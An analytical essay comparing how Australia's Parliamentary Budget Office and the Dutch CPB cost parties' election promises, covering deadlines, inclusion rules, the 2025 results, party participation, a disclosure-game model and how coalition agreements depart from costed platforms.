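Section 64MA, which parliament added to the same act in 2013, requires the report on the major parties' promises. A party counts as major if it had at least five members across both chambers of the federal parliament immediately before the caretaker period. The Liberals, the Nationals and their state branches count as a single party. Smaller parties and independents gained the option to join after a review of the office in 2016-17.

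The Parliamentary Budget Office's *2025 Election Commitments Report Appendix E* (2025) sets out the timetable for major parties.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 pm on the day before polling day | Each party gives the office a list of its commitments |
| Day after polling day | The office publishes the parties' lists |
| 3 days after the caretaker period ends | The office sends each party the list it has compiled itself, with any differences |
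| 3 days after receiving that list | The party comments |
| 48 hours before publication | The party receives the draft costings of its commitments |
| 30 days after the caretaker period ends, or 7 days before the new parliament first sits, whichever is later | The office publishes the report |

The first two deadlines fall on either side of the vote. In 2025 the parties had to submit their lists of commitments by Friday 2 May, the election was on Saturday, and the office was due to publish the lists on Sunday. The office publishes them exactly as the parties wrote them, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Parliamentary party lists of election commitments* (2025). The independents for Indi and Kooyong also submitted lists, but the final report has a chapter for only one of them, Helen Haines, the member for Indi.

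During the campaign, the office's staff keep their own register of promises instead of relying on these lists. They read everything on party websites and follow ministers and their opposition counterparts closely, particularly when those politicians appear with candidates in marginal seats. They check social media when they have time, but don't look for leaflets in letterboxes. Every week they send each party the list of promises they have found, so that arguments about it start before polling day.

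An Australian party therefore cannot keep a promise out of the report by leaving it off its list, although a Dutch party can. Changing a promise between announcing it and listing it is also risky, because the office leans towards counting an announcement as a separate promise if it differs somewhat from a similar item on the list, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *PBO guidance 4 of 4 2025 election* (2025).

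### Public, specific and material

A promise goes into the report if it is public, specific and material. It is public if a candidate or member of the party, including a retiring member, announced it before polling day. It is specific if the office has enough detail to cost it. It is material if it would change the federal budget by more than zero, alone or together with other small promises.

That last condition is far more inclusive than the CPB's minimum of 0.2 billion euros. In practice the office includes even a small grant to a particular project. It also includes spending that a party fully offsets with savings elsewhere, although the net effect is nil. Several kinds of promise still drop out:

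- changes to law or regulation that existing staff can administer;
- small administrative costs that a department could absorb;
- decisions the government took before the caretaker period, which are already in the baseline;
- spending from a large general budget that a minister can already redistribute, as in defence;
- promises that depend on an uncertain decision by someone else.

The office fills in missing details where it can. Unless the party has said otherwise, it assumes that a policy starts on 1 July after the election and continues indefinitely. It assumes that a fixed sum of money is spread evenly over four years, after which the funding ends. A party can avoid these assumptions by publicly specifying the details itself.

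A party can also avoid having a promise costed by keeping it vague. The office treats a goal without a firm mechanism as aspirational and leaves it out. A promise to end homelessness within ten years, for example, adds nothing to the cost of a party's platform. If the party also promises to build 10,000 public homes a year, the office costs the homes. A party that states only the goal will therefore have a smaller total in the report than a rival that also explains how it would reach that goal.

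Conditional promises create a similar opening. A party might offer to fund half of a railway if a state government agrees to pay the rest. The office would probably exclude this offer because the federal government cannot make the state agree. Very large engineering projects cause a different problem, because specialists can take years to estimate their cost. The office may give a range if enough public material exists. If it judges that a promise would affect the budget but cannot put a reliable figure on it, it lists the promise in the report but leaves it out of the totals.

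Some loosely worded promises still meet the specificity test. In 2025 the Coalition had a cap on tax as a share of GDP but had not said which taxes it would cut. Because the cap gave a number, the PBO included the tax cuts needed to stay under it. The test also means that the PBO gives parties no credit for savings unless they say what they would cut, whereas the CPB credits vague savings up to a maximum. But voters don't find out that the PBO has left savings out until after they have voted.

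Deciding whether a statement is a commitment or just a slogan often takes judgement. The head of the office can consider who made the statement and in what form. One party adviser told Parkinson's review that agreeing with the office on what the party had announced in 2025 was a big project, and that confirming what the party had meant was then a drawn-out process.

### The 2025 results

The Parliamentary Budget Office assessed over 2,000 announcements for the 2025 report and included 622 from the major parties and another 15 from Haines. The appendix on methods gives over 3,000 "potential commitments", apparently a looser category. The table gives the effect of each major party's promises over the four years to 2028-29, measured against the official forecast published on 7 April.

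| | Promises included | Underlying cash balance, A$ billion | Headline cash balance, A$ billion | Gross debt in 2028-29, A$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 63 | +1.0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Coalition | 214 | +6.6 | +24.9 | −35.9 |
| Greens | 345 | −5.2 | −189.3 | +192.3 |

When Australians talk about the deficit, they usually mean the underlying cash balance. This excludes money that the government lends or invests for policy purposes, while the headline balance includes it. The Greens' platform looks only slightly worse than the forecast on the underlying measure but far worse on the headline one. A party that published only the underlying balance would be giving an accurate figure that left out most of its planned borrowing.

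The Coalition's total also doesn't show how the effect on the deficit would have changed over time. Its plans would have increased the deficit by A$5.7 billion in the first year and A$4.8 billion in the second, then reduced it in the next two. By the mid-2030s, the deficit would again have been larger than forecast as defence spending rose.

Labor's own estimates were within 0.1 per cent of GDP of the office's, but that margin is wider than it sounds. Australian GDP is nearly A$3 trillion, so 0.1 per cent is almost A$3 billion, and the office estimated that Labor's promises would change the underlying balance by no more than A$0.6 billion in any of the four years. Labor could therefore have mistaken a worsening of the balance for an improvement, or the reverse, and still been within the margin.

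Labor's low count does not mean that it promised little, because parties decide how to group their promises, and one long item can replace ten short ones. A governing party also often puts much of its platform into a budget update just before it calls the election, which moves those policies into the baseline. In all five reports so far, the party in government at the time of the election had fewer than half as many commitments as its main opponent.

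| Election | Governing party | Main opposition party | Days from end of caretaker period to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Labor, 74 | Coalition, 173 | 30 |
| 2016 | Coalition, 80 | Labor, 292 | 18 |
| 2019 | Coalition, 68 | Labor, 273 | 31 |
| 2022 | Coalition, 41 | Labor, 154 | 53 |
| 2025 | Labor, 63 | Coalition, 214 | 48 |

### What voters had before polling day

Before they vote, Australians have the parties' own summaries and any PBO costings a party has chosen to release. Parties don't have to publish their totals by a particular date in the campaign. An opposition party has good reason to wait, because publishing earlier gives its opponents more time to attack the total.

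Both sides complain about this when the other does it. After the 2022 election, the Coalition senator Jane Hume accused Labor of publishing its costings only on the eve of the vote and of leaving commitments out of them. Her statement, *Independent costings show budget worse under Labor*, cites the PBO's report as confirmation of the omissions. It is partisan, but it illustrates the sequence. Labor published its costings at most a few days before the vote, and the independent comparison appeared on 14 July, 53 days after the caretaker period ended.

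A costing can reveal awkward details of a promise too late for the campaign. In 2025, for example, the Coalition promised to shrink the public service through natural attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. According to The Canberra Times, which put the planned reduction at 41,000 jobs, the PBO's costing included A$1.56 billion over six years for redundancy and incentive payments.

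Parkinson recounts that the Coalition had its own complaint about this costing. The official forecast did not state how many public servants there would be, so the office inferred from wage and employment data that numbers would fall by 22,500 over four years anyway. This reduced the saving it credited to the Coalition. The Coalition called that baseline "fictitious" and pointed out that ministers had publicly rejected such cuts. It argued that if Labor meant to keep the staff, the office should have added the cost to Labor's platform.

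This objection to the result seems reasonable, though the law gave the office little choice. The office has to use the government's published forecast even when ministers' statements conflict with it. In a Dutch election, a party hurt by the baseline can at least dispute it while voters are still deciding.

### The 2026 review

Martin Parkinson, a former head of both the Treasury and the prime minister's department, reviewed the office for a parliamentary committee, which published his review on 12 March 2026. He found that politicians of all sides trusted the office but that few people read its post-election report. The 2025 edition ran to over 2,525 pages including the individual costings, compared with 900 in 2022. Parkinson writes that the report is likely to seem like "yesterday's news" when a government returns to power with policies its own departments helped to develop.

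Parkinson still thinks that the report's existence improves campaigns. One member told the review that the office's existence held them to a higher standard in their public statements. The claim is plausible, although the evidence comes largely from interviews with 15 parliamentarians, who are the office's clients and have good reason to be pleased with it. The Labor member Julian Hill has gone further and credited the office with effectively ridding federal politics of budget black holes, but he overlooks the one that ministers claimed to have found in 2013.

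Publishing the report before the vote would be the obvious remedy, but it would require a change in the law, and Parkinson expected parties to resist. One adviser saw little sense in putting the office's timetable ahead of political strategy. Parties also keep making promises until the last days of a campaign, so a complete costing before polling day isn't currently feasible.

Parkinson made the more modest proposal that the office explore publishing its lists of potential commitments every week during the campaign, without costings. The office already compiles these lists and shows them to the parties, and the state of Victoria publishes similar ones. The office would not need a new law if it labelled the lists as provisional. Parkinson told The Canberra Times that it was hard for people to know what was and wasn't a commitment, and that costing everything weekly would be "ridiculous".

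The lists would give journalists and outside economists material to analyse before the vote. They could also expose vague promises, since a much-repeated slogan would not appear among the party's listed commitments. Parkinson records several objections. Checking the lists with parties takes a lot of time when party staff have little to spare. Parties may be less frank with the office if the results go online within days. An incomplete or mistaken list could damage the office's credibility in the middle of a campaign. The review found merit in the idea but reached no firm conclusion about how to do it.

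In *Report release* (2026), the head of the office, Sam Reinhardt, welcomed the review on the day it was released and promised the committee a formal response after working through all 23 recommendations, but did not comment on any one of them. In May the office was still considering how to respond (Parliamentary Budget Office, *PBO Activity Report 2025-26 Quarter 3*, 2026).

The office's funding has not grown in real terms since 2019-20, while requests have reached a record. It receives an extra A$500,000 in election years, the same sum as in 2013-14. In May the committee's chair, Josh Burns, warned parliament that the shortfall would seriously erode the office's work if nobody addressed it, and quoted Parkinson's call for more money (Burns 2026, *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee*). Parkinson notes that no minister argues for the office when the government draws up its budget, and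 that governments have little incentive to pay for a service that mostly helps their opponents.

Unlike federal law, New South Wales law requires the government and the opposition to submit their promises to the state's budget office, which publishes the budget impact before the vote. On 12 October 2026 the state Labor treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, said he would seek to extend the requirement to One Nation, an anti-immigration party, for the election in March 2027. A late-August poll had Labor on 32 per cent, the Coalition on 25 and One Nation on 23, according to The Queenslander's *One Nation slams push to force campaign policy costing* (2026).

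One Nation has had access to the federal office but has not used it. Its state leader called the plan "a political stitch-up", and its federal deputy, Barnaby Joyce, said his own economic advisers were more reliable. Josh Sunman, an academic at Flinders University, thought refusing made strategic sense because many of the party's supporters are angry with the two major parties and do not look closely at policy detail. The Greens also opposed the plan, arguing that costing One Nation's promises would give the party undue credibility.

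## Which Dutch parties take part, and what they gain

The number of Dutch parties taking part in the CPB's costing rose for three decades, but the costing never included every party in parliament. Bolhuis lists three parties in 1986, four in 1989, five in 1994 and 1998, eight in 2002 and 2006, nine in 2010, ten in 2012 and eleven in 2017. The number then fell to ten in 2021 and eight in 2023, and returned to ten in 2025.

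| Election | Took part | Eligible | Participants' seats before (of 150) | Participants' seats after (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3 | 13 | 128 (85%) | 133 (89%) |
| 2017 | 11 | 14 | 131 (87%) | 119 (79%) |
| 2021 | 10 | 13 | 123 (82%) | 111 (74%) |
| 2023 | 8 | 16 | 104 (69%) | 72 (48%) |
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 99 (66%) | 106 (71%) |

The seat counts follow the official results, and "before" means the seats the participants had won at the previous election. Bolhuis's *Technocratiseren om te depolitiseren* gives a different count for 2021, with 121 seats before and 110 after, presumably because a few members had left their parties between elections.

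The CPB invites only parties that won seats at the previous election, because it does not have the staff to cost every party's manifesto. According to its *Charted Choices 2022-2025* (2021), 37 parties stood that year and the bureau invited 13. The CPB says 26 parties were on the ballot in 2023. A new party therefore fights its first election without a costing, unless the CPB makes an exception.

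The party counts are not quite comparable from year to year. GroenLinks and the PvdA have run as a single list since 2023, so that year's eight participants would previously have counted as nine. The eleven in 2017 included three small groups, DENK, VNL and VP, whose members had broken away from other parties during the term. Without them, eight of the eleven parties that had won seats in 2012 took part, or 73 per cent. Measured this way, participation peaked in 2010 and 2012 at nine out of ten parties. It was 77 per cent in 2021 and fell to half in 2023.

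Participation, measured by seats, peaked in 2010, when the nine parties that took part won 148 of the 150 seats. The only party elected without a costing was the PvdD, an animal rights party, which won the other two. Participating parties have won a smaller share of seats ever since, mainly because of one party.

### The PVV drops out

The PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right, anti-immigration party, had its platform costed in 2010 and 2012 and then stopped. Dutch News wrote in 2025 that the party had always refused, which is a common mistake. According to Bolhuis, the PVV was the only party up to 2017 to have its platform costed for one election and then stand at the next without a costing.

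Bolhuis doesn't explain why the PVV withdrew. After its first costing, the party won 24 seats, joined the coalition negotiations and agreed to support a minority government from outside. During the second, journalists discovered that the party had left its central promise, to leave the European Union, off the list it gave the CPB. It lost nine seats. In 2017 it skipped the costing and gained five seats. These results don't show that the costing affected the PVV's vote, but this record gave the party no reason to return.

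### 2023: the winner had no costing

Parties had until 9 August to sign up for costing of their manifestos for the November 2023 election. Five days later, DutchNews.nl's *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023) reported refusals from the farmers' party BBB, the Socialist Party (SP), the minority rights party Denk and the far right. The Party for the Animals (PvdD) had also refused, as it had in 2021. The SP's refusal was the most surprising, because the party had taken part in every costing since 2002. Its leader, Lilian Marijnissen, did not want to join a tug of war over a percentage point of economic growth. A PvdD spokesman said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money".

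By November, DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* listed seven parties that had declined to take part: the PVV, NSC, BBB, SP, PvdD, Denk and FvD, another far-right party. It reported that a growing number of parties considered the CPB's models "neo liberal". Two parties with one seat each, 50PLUS and BIJ1, were also missing.

NSC doesn't quite belong on that list of refusers, because it was also too late to take part. When sign-up closed, its founder, Pieter Omtzigt, had not yet said whether he would field a party, and the CPB invited only parties that had already won a seat. Omtzigt would probably have refused an invitation, since he had long complained that the bureau was too dominant in politics.

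The PVV won the election with 37 seats. The parties with costings fell from 104 seats to 72, less than half of the chamber. The PVV, the VVD, NSC and BBB then formed a coalition with 88 seats. The negotiators had CPB figures for the VVD's platform but not for those of the other three parties, which held 64 of the 88 seats.

BBB is the most telling of the three. The PVV, the VVD and NSC had 81 seats between them, five more than a majority required, so they did not need BBB's seven in the lower house. BBB was still valuable to them because it was the largest party in the Senate. During the campaign, *Het doorrekenen van verkiezingsprogramma's komt voort uit een dwaas maakbaarheidsgeloof*, a column in Wynia's Week, had advised BBB not to bother with a CPB costing. It predicted, more or less correctly, that the other parties would not be able to bypass BBB in the coalition talks, and that BBB's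 presence there would break the tradition that only parties with a costing could really compete for a place in government.

### 2025: two newcomers and five refusals

NSC and BBB both took part for the first time in 2025, according to the CPB, though people sometimes describe this as a return. By then both had governed and had seats that entitled them to an invitation.

*CPB analysis*, an article in VU Amsterdam's newspaper Ad Valvas, names the PVV, the PvdD and the SP as parties that did not take part. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, adds FvD. Ten of the fifteen lists that won seats in 2023 took part, so the fifth absentee must have been Denk.

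The two newcomers did not visibly benefit from having a costing. NSC lost all 20 of its seats and BBB fell from seven to four. Other participants gained seats, with D66 rising from nine to 26 and the CDA from five to 18. Among the parties without a costing, the PVV fell from 37 to 26 and FvD rose from three to seven.

The next coalition consisted of D66, the VVD and the CDA, all of which had taken part. They also asked the CPB and its environmental sister institute, the PBL, to analyse their coalition agreement (CPB and PBL, *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, 2026). The PVV's absence from the coalition is weak evidence that the old pattern has returned and that refusing a costing again puts a party at a disadvantage. Most other parties had ruled out governing with the PVV because it had brought down the previous cabinet in June 2025.

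In his 2021 article, Bolhuis estimated that about a quarter of parliament saw little or no value in the costings, and thought this share was gradually growing. By seats, the share was 26 per cent after the 2021 election, 52 per cent after 2023 and 29 per cent after 2025. So far this looks more like a jump at one election than a steady rise, although the norm has clearly not regained the near-universal support it had in 2010.

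### No sign of extra votes

Taking part occupies a party's staff and leading politicians for months before an election, when they are already busy. The obvious reason to do it would be that voters reward parties for taking part, which Bolhuis tested on the nine editions from 1986 to 2017.

He found no electoral reward for taking part. Parties with a costing lost 0.74 seats on average, while those without one gained 2.22. He warns against reading this as a penalty, because the CDA and the PvdA took part every time and were in long-term decline for other reasons. He also tested whether parties with better costing results did better in elections, by comparing each party's gain or loss in seats with its scores on seven measures, including unemployment, the budget balance and purchasing power. He found practically no relationship, with correlations ranging from −0.01 to 0.10. Three new or breakaway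 parties, DPK in 2012 and VNL and VP in 2017, completed the process and won no seats.

The two elections since 2021 fit this finding. Participants lost 32 seats between them in 2023 and gained seven in 2025.

Bolhuis thinks parties may take part to avoid losing votes. A party that refuses can be accused of having something to hide, and the pressure is greater if a direct rival has signed up. His example is 50PLUS, a pensioners' party that skipped the 2017 costing. It wanted to lower the state pension age to 65 and said, by its own calculations, that this would cost nothing extra. The CPB had put the cost of the same measure at 12 billion euros in other parties' platforms. Journalists challenged 50PLUS's claim, the party fell in the polls, and its leaders ended up defending the plan with CPB figures.

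Bolhuis himself calls the evidence for this claim anecdotal, and most of his anecdotes suggest the opposite. He gives six cases of parties that suffered in the polls or at the election, and in five of them the party had taken part. In 1994, for instance, the costing revealed that the CDA would freeze state pensions, and the party then lost 20 seats. In 2012 the SP turned out to want a later pension age that depended on income, and it lost its large lead in the polls. Judging by these cases alone, the costing seems to harm parties at least as often as it protects them.

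Taking part also gives a party's opponents figures they can use against it. Jaspers recounts that in October 2025 Frans Timmermans, the leader of GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the VVD on television because, by the CPB's figures, its platform would push more than 150,000 people into poverty. Timmermans could not make the same attack on the PVV, because no such figure existed for its platform.

Parties have adapted to this risk by writing less about public finances in their manifestos. In the 1980s, the five parties that took part most regularly devoted an average of five pages to the subject. By 2012 the average was one page, mostly general phrases about sound budgets. Journalists have little to compare with the costing when a manifesto contains few figures.

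### A ticket to the negotiations

Bolhuis's strongest finding is that parties with a costing were far more likely to join coalition negotiations after an election. Between 1986 and 2017, parties with a costing won seats 60 times and went on to negotiate in 32 of those cases (53 per cent). Parties without one won seats 33 times and negotiated only once (3 per cent). The exception was the LPF, the party of the murdered populist Pim Fortuyn, which won 26 seats in 2002 and which the CDA and the VVD could not realistically ignore.

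The pattern held in 2021, when all six parties still in contention that summer had been taking part since 2002 or earlier. It reversed after the 2023 election. Of the parties that won seats, only one of the eight with a costing, the VVD, joined the government, compared with three of the seven without one.

The 53 per cent does not measure how much a costing improves a party's chances of joining the negotiations. Bolhuis points out that large parties are more likely to end up there whatever they do, and large parties are also the ones that take part. His 93 cases can be sorted by party size, using the official results, to check how much this matters.

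| Seats won, 1986–2017 | With a costing | Without a costing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | 42 | 2 |
| Fewer than ten | 18 | 31 |

The comparison between 53 and 3 per cent is therefore mostly a comparison between large and small parties. The CDA, the PvdA and the VVD account for 27 of the 60 cases with a costing, and they would have dominated coalition talks even if the CPB had never existed. The only large parties without a costing were the LPF, which got into government, and the PVV in 2017, which most other parties had ruled out as a coalition partner anyway.

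Among small parties, having a costing may still be linked to reaching coalition negotiations. The ChristenUnie, a Christian party, took part and entered government after winning six seats in 2006 and five in 2017, whereas none of the 31 small parties without a costing reached negotiations. With so few cases, this could be chance. The SGP, an orthodox Protestant party, took part five times in this period and never reached negotiations.

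Political position also makes the comparison harder. A moderate party that hopes to govern has good reason to take part, and other parties would want to talk to it with or without a costing. A party that would rather stay in opposition can avoid the work by not taking part. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the costing from the effect of wanting to govern.

Still, selection is probably only part of the explanation. The SP once admitted that it had joined so that other parties would see it as politically mature. GroenLinks and the PVV, which also began as radical opposition parties, eventually signed up. Outsiders seem to use the costing to decide which parties to consider. *Coalitieradar belastingen* (Baarsma, Jakma and van der Maas, 2025), a guide to tax plans for the consultancy PwC, covered only parties that were likely to join coalition talks and had a CPB costing.

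Fewer parties submit their plans to the PBL for environmental analysis than to the CPB for costing, although both exercises are voluntary, demand similar work and are run by equally official bodies. In 2017 seven parties went to the PBL and eleven to the CPB. In 2010 and 2012 the two institutes published jointly, and participants had to accept both analyses. In 2021 the VVD, then the largest party, turned the PBL down because of how it assessed nuclear power, and went on to lead the next government. Dutch parties therefore do not accept every official analysis they are offered. The CPB's costing probably matters more because the bureau uses the same methods on the coalition agreement, so a party that has been through it already knows those methods when negotiations begin.

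Like most political professionals, I think this evidence suggests that a costing helps a party that other parties might want in government and does little for anyone else.

### Why silence ought to look bad

Economists have two explanations for why someone would volunteer to be examined. Bolhuis uses signalling, an idea from Michael Spence's work on education. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able people get degrees more easily, so the employer can infer something about ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Similarly, a party that spends months having its plans examined shows voters and possible coalition partners that it is serious. The signal is informative because the examination is a burden, and a heavier one for a party whose plans are a mess.

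Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the other explanation in 1981. It concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and it doesn't depend on any burden. If a seller could prove the quality of its goods but doesn't, buyers should assume they are of the lowest quality.

In a hypothetical election, five parties have plans that would leave budget shortfalls of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 billion euros. Each party has seen its own figure in confidence and can publish it or withhold it. Voters know the five figures but not which party each belongs to, and the larger they believe a party's shortfall is, the less they like that party. If no party publishes its figure, voters assume the average for every party.

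| Parties still silent | Hole that voters assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 10 | The parties with 2 and 6 |
| 10, 14, 18 | 14 | The party with 10 |
| 14, 18 | 16 | The party with 14 |
| 18 | 18 | Nobody |

The two soundest parties publish because voters would otherwise think their plans worse than they are. The parties that haven't published then look worse on average, which gives the next soundest a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst party has nothing to gain from publishing, and voters can work out its figure anyway. Each party can foresee this outcome, so they don't need to go through the steps one after another.

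If publishing takes work and distracts a party, the process stops a little earlier. Suppose this hurts a party as much as an extra 3 billion in its budget hole. The first three parties still publish. The fourth would fare like a party with a hole of 17 billion if it published and 16 billion if it kept quiet, so it keeps quiet, as does the fifth.

The Dutch procedure is surprisingly close to this model. A party sees its results in confidence before it has to commit itself, and according to Bolhuis the CPB publishes only with the party's explicit approval. The argument nevertheless depends on several premises:

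- voters know that the party could have published a figure;
- nobody can fake the figure;
- publishing is cheap compared with what is at stake;
- voters agree on which figures are good;
- voters notice a refusal, and they trust the examiner.

The CPB ensures the second by publishing the results itself. The first is less certain, because a new party such as NSC in 2023 can truthfully say it wasn't invited, and voters can't tell a party that withdrew after seeing its results from one that never signed up. The work is manageable for a large party, but less so for one with three seats and few staff.

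The PvdD rejects the fourth premise. It regards economic growth as the source of many problems, so its supporters might not mind a figure showing lower growth. Voters therefore can't infer from the missing figure whether the party's plans are sound.

The last premise, that voters who see no figure will suspect a bad one, matters most for the PVV and similar parties. But voters who think the CPB is biased have no reason to draw that conclusion, and they may even resent a party for cooperating with it.

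A small extension of the example shows how much difference this makes. Let *q* be the share of a party's potential voters who trust the examiner, *h* the party's true hole, and *s* the hole that trusting voters assume if it stays silent. Let *k* be the damage that cooperation does among the voters who distrust the examiner. Leaving aside the cost of the work, the party gains by publishing only if

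*q* × (*s* − *h*) > (1 − *q*) × *k*

In this example, voters assume a hole of 14 for a silent party, and *k* is 3. If 90 per cent of its potential voters trust the examiner, the party with a hole of 10 gains 3.6 and loses 0.3 by publishing. If only 30 per cent do, it would gain 1.2 and lose 2.1, so it stays silent. Even the party with the smallest hole, 2, would stay silent if fewer than a fifth of its potential voters trusted the examiner.

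This also affects voters who trust the CPB completely. When some parties with sound plans stay silent because their supporters distrust it, these voters can't tell whether a silent party has a small hole in its budget or a huge one. Parties with something to hide can then stay silent without giving it away.

Parties can also influence how much their supporters trust the examiner. BIJ1 (2022), a small left-wing party, explained its refusal to take part in a pamphlet that called the CPB's models ideological rather than neutral. A party that persuades its supporters of this, whether or not it is right, no longer has to worry about how they will interpret its refusal.

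For decades, other politicians were the audience that mattered. Most of them trust the CPB and know exactly what it means when a party refuses to submit its platform. But they also need enough seats to govern, and after the 2023 election the VVD, which had submitted its platform as usual, formed a coalition with three parties that had not.

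## What happens to promises once they are costed

Costing could change a promise before the public sees it, because a party may drop a measure that proves too expensive. It could also make parties more likely to keep their promises in government, or give voters new information. There is good evidence on what Dutch parties agree to after an election, but very little on what they change beforehand or what voters learn.

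### Changes before publication

Dutch parties can revise their promises after the CPB shows them draft results. According to Bolhuis, the drafts never become public, so nobody outside the process knows how many promises change.

The CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2008-2011* (2006) says that parties sometimes spent the same euro twice in their first submission, and that discussions with the bureau always resolved this. Such corrections clearly benefit a party that would otherwise have campaigned on faulty arithmetic. But the CPB gave no names or amounts, and it was describing its own work.

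Albers writes that it first became clear in 1994 how costing forced parties to adapt their plans. His chapter on that election covers the CDA and GroenLinks, which had been critical of the exercise. In a heading he sums up the GroenLinks costing as "meer realo", Green party slang for more pragmatic, and adds that scepticism remained. Even here the cause is uncertain, since a party becoming more interested in governing might both moderate its plans and ask for a costing.

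Revisions don't always make a plan better. In 1986 parties adjusted their unemployment figures by hand until they reached the number they wanted, and a party today could redesign a measure only because another version scores better. The effect of costing is also uncertain in Australia, where Labor's own figures in 2025 were close to the PBO's, but nobody knows how close they would have been without the office.

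The CPB could measure the effect fairly easily. Each party would state what it expects each measure to cost when it submits its plans. The bureau could then check whether parties more often dropped or shrank the measures that turned out much more expensive than expected. Publishing only the combined result for all parties would protect individual parties' drafts. Historians may also be able to recover some older drafts from the archives of the CPB, GroenLinks and the PvdA. Albers got access to these archives only two weeks before his thesis was due and made little use of them.

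### Nine elections, nine coalition agreements

Much more is known about the next stage, because the CPB usually costs the coalition agreement as well. Bolhuis compared the two sets of results for nine elections from 1986 to 2017. He could use only the final, public figures. Some of his comparisons cover fewer elections because the CPB changed some definitions over the years and did not publish every variable throughout, as his chapter *Dataset en methode* explains.

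For each coalition, he averaged the partners' platforms, weighted by their seats. Suppose a party with 40 seats wants to raise spending by 2 billion euros and its partner, with 20 seats, wants to cut it by 4 billion. The weighted average is

(40 × 2 − 20 × 4) / 60 = 0

If their agreement raises spending by 3 billion, they have agreed to spend 3 billion more than they promised between them.

| | Correlation between platforms and agreements | Average difference in the agreements |
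|---|---|---|
| Total public spending | 0.95 | 0.39% of GDP higher |
| Total taxes and social contributions | 0.87 | 0.38% of GDP higher |
| Purchasing power of all households, 1998–2017 | 0.93 | 0.01 percentage points lower |

The high correlations mean that when coalition partners had promised more spending than usual, they generally agreed on more spending than usual, not that the amounts matched. If every coalition had agreed to spend exactly 5 billion euros more than its partners promised, the correlation would still be 1.

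At the current size of the Dutch economy, 0.39 per cent of GDP is nearly 5 billion euros a year. The trade publication Nextens reported the average overspend as 3 billion euros, presumably because the economy was smaller for most of the period. Taxes rose by almost as much as spending, so the budget balance was only 0.07 per cent of GDP worse than the partners had promised. Coalition partners seem to settle their differences partly by letting each other spend more and raising taxes to pay for it.

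Households bear most of this. Almost all parties promise them considerable tax relief, but from 2002 to 2017 coalition agreements gave them less than the coalition partners had proposed on average, by 0.52 per cent of GDP. Almost all parties proposed to raise taxes on companies, but coalitions often cut those taxes instead. Education was the only area of spending that got less than promised, by 0.08 per cent of GDP, although nearly every governing party had wanted to spend more on it. People on benefits did better than the platforms implied, and people on middle incomes did worse.

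Bolhuis found these patterns regardless of which parties were negotiating. A voter could have predicted them, and costing made them measurable but did not prevent them.

These are all totals, so a coalition could match its partners' average on spending while replacing every measure they had proposed. *Election Pledges and Coalition Agreements in The Netherlands, 1986-1994* (Thomson 1999) instead checked which individual pledges of the four main Dutch parties the coalition agreements supported, across three elections. Thomson concluded that the parties do negotiate over policy in coalition talks, and that the talks give them a unique opportunity to put their own priorities on the government's agenda. Some political scientists had previously described the talks as a ritual dance that mainly serves to satisfy party members, with contentious matters left out of the text.

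A coalition agreement is still only a plan. Neither comparison shows whether the government went on to do what the agreement said.

### A coalition that outspent all its partners

The coalition agreement of December 2021 is the clearest case of parties departing from their costed platforms. All four partners, the VVD, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie, had taken part in that year's costing. Bolhuis (2022), in *Rutte IV is het kabinet dat bij elkaar gekocht werd*, found that they agreed to spend 26.1 billion euros more than the baseline in 2025. The ChristenUnie had promised the largest increase of the four, 16.1 billion. The platforms closest to the agreed figure came from GroenLinks (29.2 billion) and the PvdA (33.3 billion), which were both left out of the negotiations.

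The deficit would reach 2.7 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 1.9 per cent under the partners' platforms. The plans included a climate fund of 35 billion euros and a nitrogen fund of 25 billion, neither of which the parties had announced during the campaign. Households would get 11.4 billion euros less tax relief than the platforms had promised on average.

Bolhuis suggests three reasons for the change. The forecast for public debt in 2025 fell from 59.7 to 54.0 per cent of GDP during the talks, interest rates were low, and the parties wanted to end the longest coalition formation in Dutch history. Their platforms were more than nine months old by then. The coalition asked the CPB to cost the agreement only after parliament passed a motion calling for it.

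### The 2026 agreement

D66, the VVD and the CDA reached the most recent agreement, after the October 2025 election. The table compares it with their platforms, using costings by the CPB alone and by the CPB and PBL jointly. All figures are differences from the baseline in 2030, except purchasing power, which is the yearly average for 2027–2030. The average across the platforms weights the parties by their seats (26, 22 and 18), as Bolhuis's does.

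| | D66 | VVD | CDA | Weighted average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending, € billion | +19.0 | −9.8 | +4.8 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Taxes, € billion | +7.5 | −7.9 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +5.8 |
| Taxes on households, € billion | −1.6 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | +4.0 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Median purchasing power, % a year | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

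The CPB's update to its baseline between the two costings explains little of the gap. The projected deficit for 2030 fell only from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent of GDP, and the projected growth in purchasing power did not change.

In some areas the negotiators settled almost exactly on the partners' average. The agreement cuts health spending by 7.9 billion euros relative to the baseline, compared with an average of 7.7 billion. Education gets an extra 1.6 billion, the same as the average, although D66 wanted 5.1 billion more and the VVD 1.5 billion less. Even when the totals match, the measures can change. The agreement raises the health insurance deductible to 520 euros in 2030, while the VVD's platform had proposed 440.

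None of the three parties had proposed to raise taxes on households overall, yet the agreement raises them by 4.0 billion euros. Most of the increase comes from letting tax brackets and credits lag behind inflation in 2027 and 2028, which the coalition calls a "freedom contribution". Compared with the average of the platforms, households are 6.8 billion euros worse off, or a little over half a per cent of GDP. That is close to the average shortfall Bolhuis found for 2002 to 2017. Companies again face a smaller increase than the platforms implied, 1.8 billion euros instead of 2.9 billion. Contrary to the earlier pattern, the coalition agreed to spend less in total than its partners had promised.

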